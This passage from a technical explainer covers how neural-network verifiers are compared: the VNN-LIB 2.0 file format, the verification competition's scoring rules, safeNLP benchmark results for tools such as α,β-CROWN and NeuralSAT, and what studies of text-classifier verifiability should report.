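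Open cases can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. A wider version of the same image classifier had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, almost 6 points lower than the narrower version, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its images. The share of images that are classified correctly and robustly is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

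An average certified radius can't be converted into the percentage of sentences certified at a given distance. If four sentences have certified radii of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17, the average is 0.05, but only one sentence is certified at that distance. If all four have a radius of 0.05, the average is the same and all four are certified. If a study published every radius, readers could calculate the percentage certified at any distance, but they could compare it only with results for the same norm and embedding.

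### A common file format

Researchers can remove some of these differences by exchanging files. The competition uses ONNX files for networks and VNN-LIB files for properties. A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample's inputs and outputs must meet. It is useful for comparisons only if every tool interprets it the same way.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) argues that the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, type system or definition of what a query means. It also relied on ONNX, whose meaning is defined informally and keeps changing. By contrast, a query in SMT-LIB, the corresponding format for satisfiability solvers, is self-contained and has a fixed meaning.

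The new version addresses this with what Daggitt calls a network theory, an abstract statement of the minimum a network format must define for a query to make sense. This lets VNN-LIB have a formal meaning that doesn't depend on a particular version of ONNX.

Version 2.0 also allows queries that the old format couldn't express, such as properties that involve several networks or use one network more than once. It supports a wider range of arithmetic constraints, which should make it easier to publish regions such as zonotopes. All 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026 supplied files in the new format, though tools fell back on the old version when they couldn't parse something in the new one. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

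A standard file still describes only the part of the problem that the verifier handles. For a text box, the files contain the small network N, 60 limits and a condition on two scores. They don't need to include the original sentence, its alterations or the embedding E. Nobody could tell from these files alone whether a box encloses careful rewordings or random points.

### How the competition scores tools

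A tool gets 10 points for each correct result and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then express its total for each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's total, so the best tool scores 100 even if it left many cases unresolved. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the difficult image properties described above, although it resolved only 38 of the 60.

Every benchmark has equal weight in the final score, whatever its size. The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 properties and a benchmark of control systems has 12, so settling one control property can add as much to the score as settling 90 safeNLP properties.

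On safeNLP, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers on 963 boxes but lost 12,900 in penalties for 86 errors, which reduced its score to zero. Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool, settled 937 boxes without errors and scored 86.8. The heavy penalty is reasonable because a false proof is worse than no answer, but it makes the score a poor substitute for the number of regions proved.

Developers also choose the settings for their own tools, sometimes separately for each benchmark. The results therefore reflect expert tuning, and a researcher using the default settings may prove less.

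### The safeNLP results

The table gives the number of boxes each tool proved and refuted in the two years. The 2025 figures follow the stricter rule for counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 418 | 662 | 100 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 418 | 662 | 100 |
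| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 387 | 660 | 96.9 |
| Bright | – | – | 278 | 659 | 86.8 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 254 | 645 | 83.2 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 258 | 639 | 83.1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 161 | 662 | 76.2 |
| n2v | – | – | 161 | 644 | 74.5 |
| ACT | – | – | 139 | 585 | 67.0 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 0 | 203 | 18.8 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 262 | 579 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 390 | 573 | 0 |
| Agate | – | – | 162 | 0 | 0 |

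All the tools in a given year received the same boxes, networks and rules, so their results are comparable. Because α,β-CROWN settled every box in both years, its figures also describe the networks. The property held on 40.1% of the 2025 boxes and 38.7% of the 2026 boxes. A later tool can't prove more of these boxes unless it makes errors, so the benchmark no longer separates the strongest verifiers.

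The benchmark's designers select the boxes at random, and a new selection would be enough to explain the small drop of 15 proofs between the years. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the networks became less robust.

The combined percentage also depends on how many boxes come from each dataset. Suppose the two networks had the rates that Casadio and colleagues found, 15.92% for robot questions and 70.61% for medical questions. A benchmark with 20% medical boxes would then have a verifiability of about 27%, and one with 50% would have about 43%. The published results do not report the two networks separately.

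A shared benchmark makes the tools comparable, but it doesn't show whether the boxes represent language. The organisers could still run the tools, check the counterexamples and publish a ranking if every box were replaced with a random one of the same size. The benchmark's description calls the alterations "meaning-preserving", but annotators rejected the labels of at least a fifth of the Vicuna robot questions they judged, so some of the 418 proofs may guarantee that the network gives a wrong answer. A tool also gets 10 points for refuting a box even if no sentence produces the counterexample vector.

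### Two results that look alike

Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% for a classifier of film reviews, and Casadio and colleagues reported 73.47% for their medical classifier after adversarial training and filtering. Both figures come from deterministic proofs about text classifiers, and they differ by less than one point.

| | Jia and colleagues | Casadio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | 74.2% | 73.47% |
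| What it counts | 1,000 test reviews, positive and negative | 989 boxes around positive training questions |
| What counts as a success | correct label proved for every listed variant | positive label proved for every point in the box |
| Region | word substitutions from a list | typos, word changes and rewordings of a sentence |
| Where the proof starts | word vectors | sentence vectors with 30 coordinates |
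| Verifier | interval bounds, incomplete | Marabou, complete |
| A classifier that always answers "positive" | about 50% | 100% |

The last row shows how different the measures are. About half of the film reviews are negative, while all the medical boxes belong to the positive class.

Counting only correctly classified reviews makes the two measures slightly more alike. The film classifier got about 81% of unaltered reviews right, so proofs covered about 92% of the reviews it classified correctly. But this figure still applies to both classes and to new reviews, while the medical boxes surround positive questions from the classifier's training data.

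To convert the medical result, the researchers would have to run a new experiment. They would draw regions around new questions from both classes, then count the questions that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Even then, the two percentages would measure robustness to different changes, one to word swaps in a long review and the other to changes in the vector of a short question. We can't tell from either result which classifier is more robust for the people who use it.

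### What a study should report

Casadio and colleagues propose that studies report generalisability and embedding error alongside verifiability. They also treat the alterations, the regions drawn from them, the training and the verifier as separate choices, which earlier studies often combined. Their survey compares earlier work by dataset, alterations, embedding, network size, training, verifier and type of guarantee.

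A reader would need at least the following to interpret a verifiability figure:

- The number of regions proved, refuted and open, given separately for each network and certified class.
- How the researchers chose the regions, including whether they surround training or test sentences and whether anyone removed easy or difficult cases.
- The embedding, the number of coordinates and the size of the regions. For balls and cubes, this includes the norm and ε. For boxes, the spread of side lengths is more useful than the average volume.
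- The network and its training, with its accuracy, precision and recall on unaltered text.
- The verifier's version and settings, the hardware and the time limit, including how the study treats start-up time.
- Whether the guarantee is a proof or a statistical estimate. For an estimate, the study should give the confidence level and the number of samples.
- The share of independently written sentences of the right class that fall inside proved regions, and the share of all regions, proved or not, that contain a sentence of the wrong class.

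Publishing the network and property files would let other researchers rerun the checks with a different verifier. To find out which sentences the regions contain, they would also need the original sentences, the alterations and the exact embedding, including any rotation or reduction of its coordinates.
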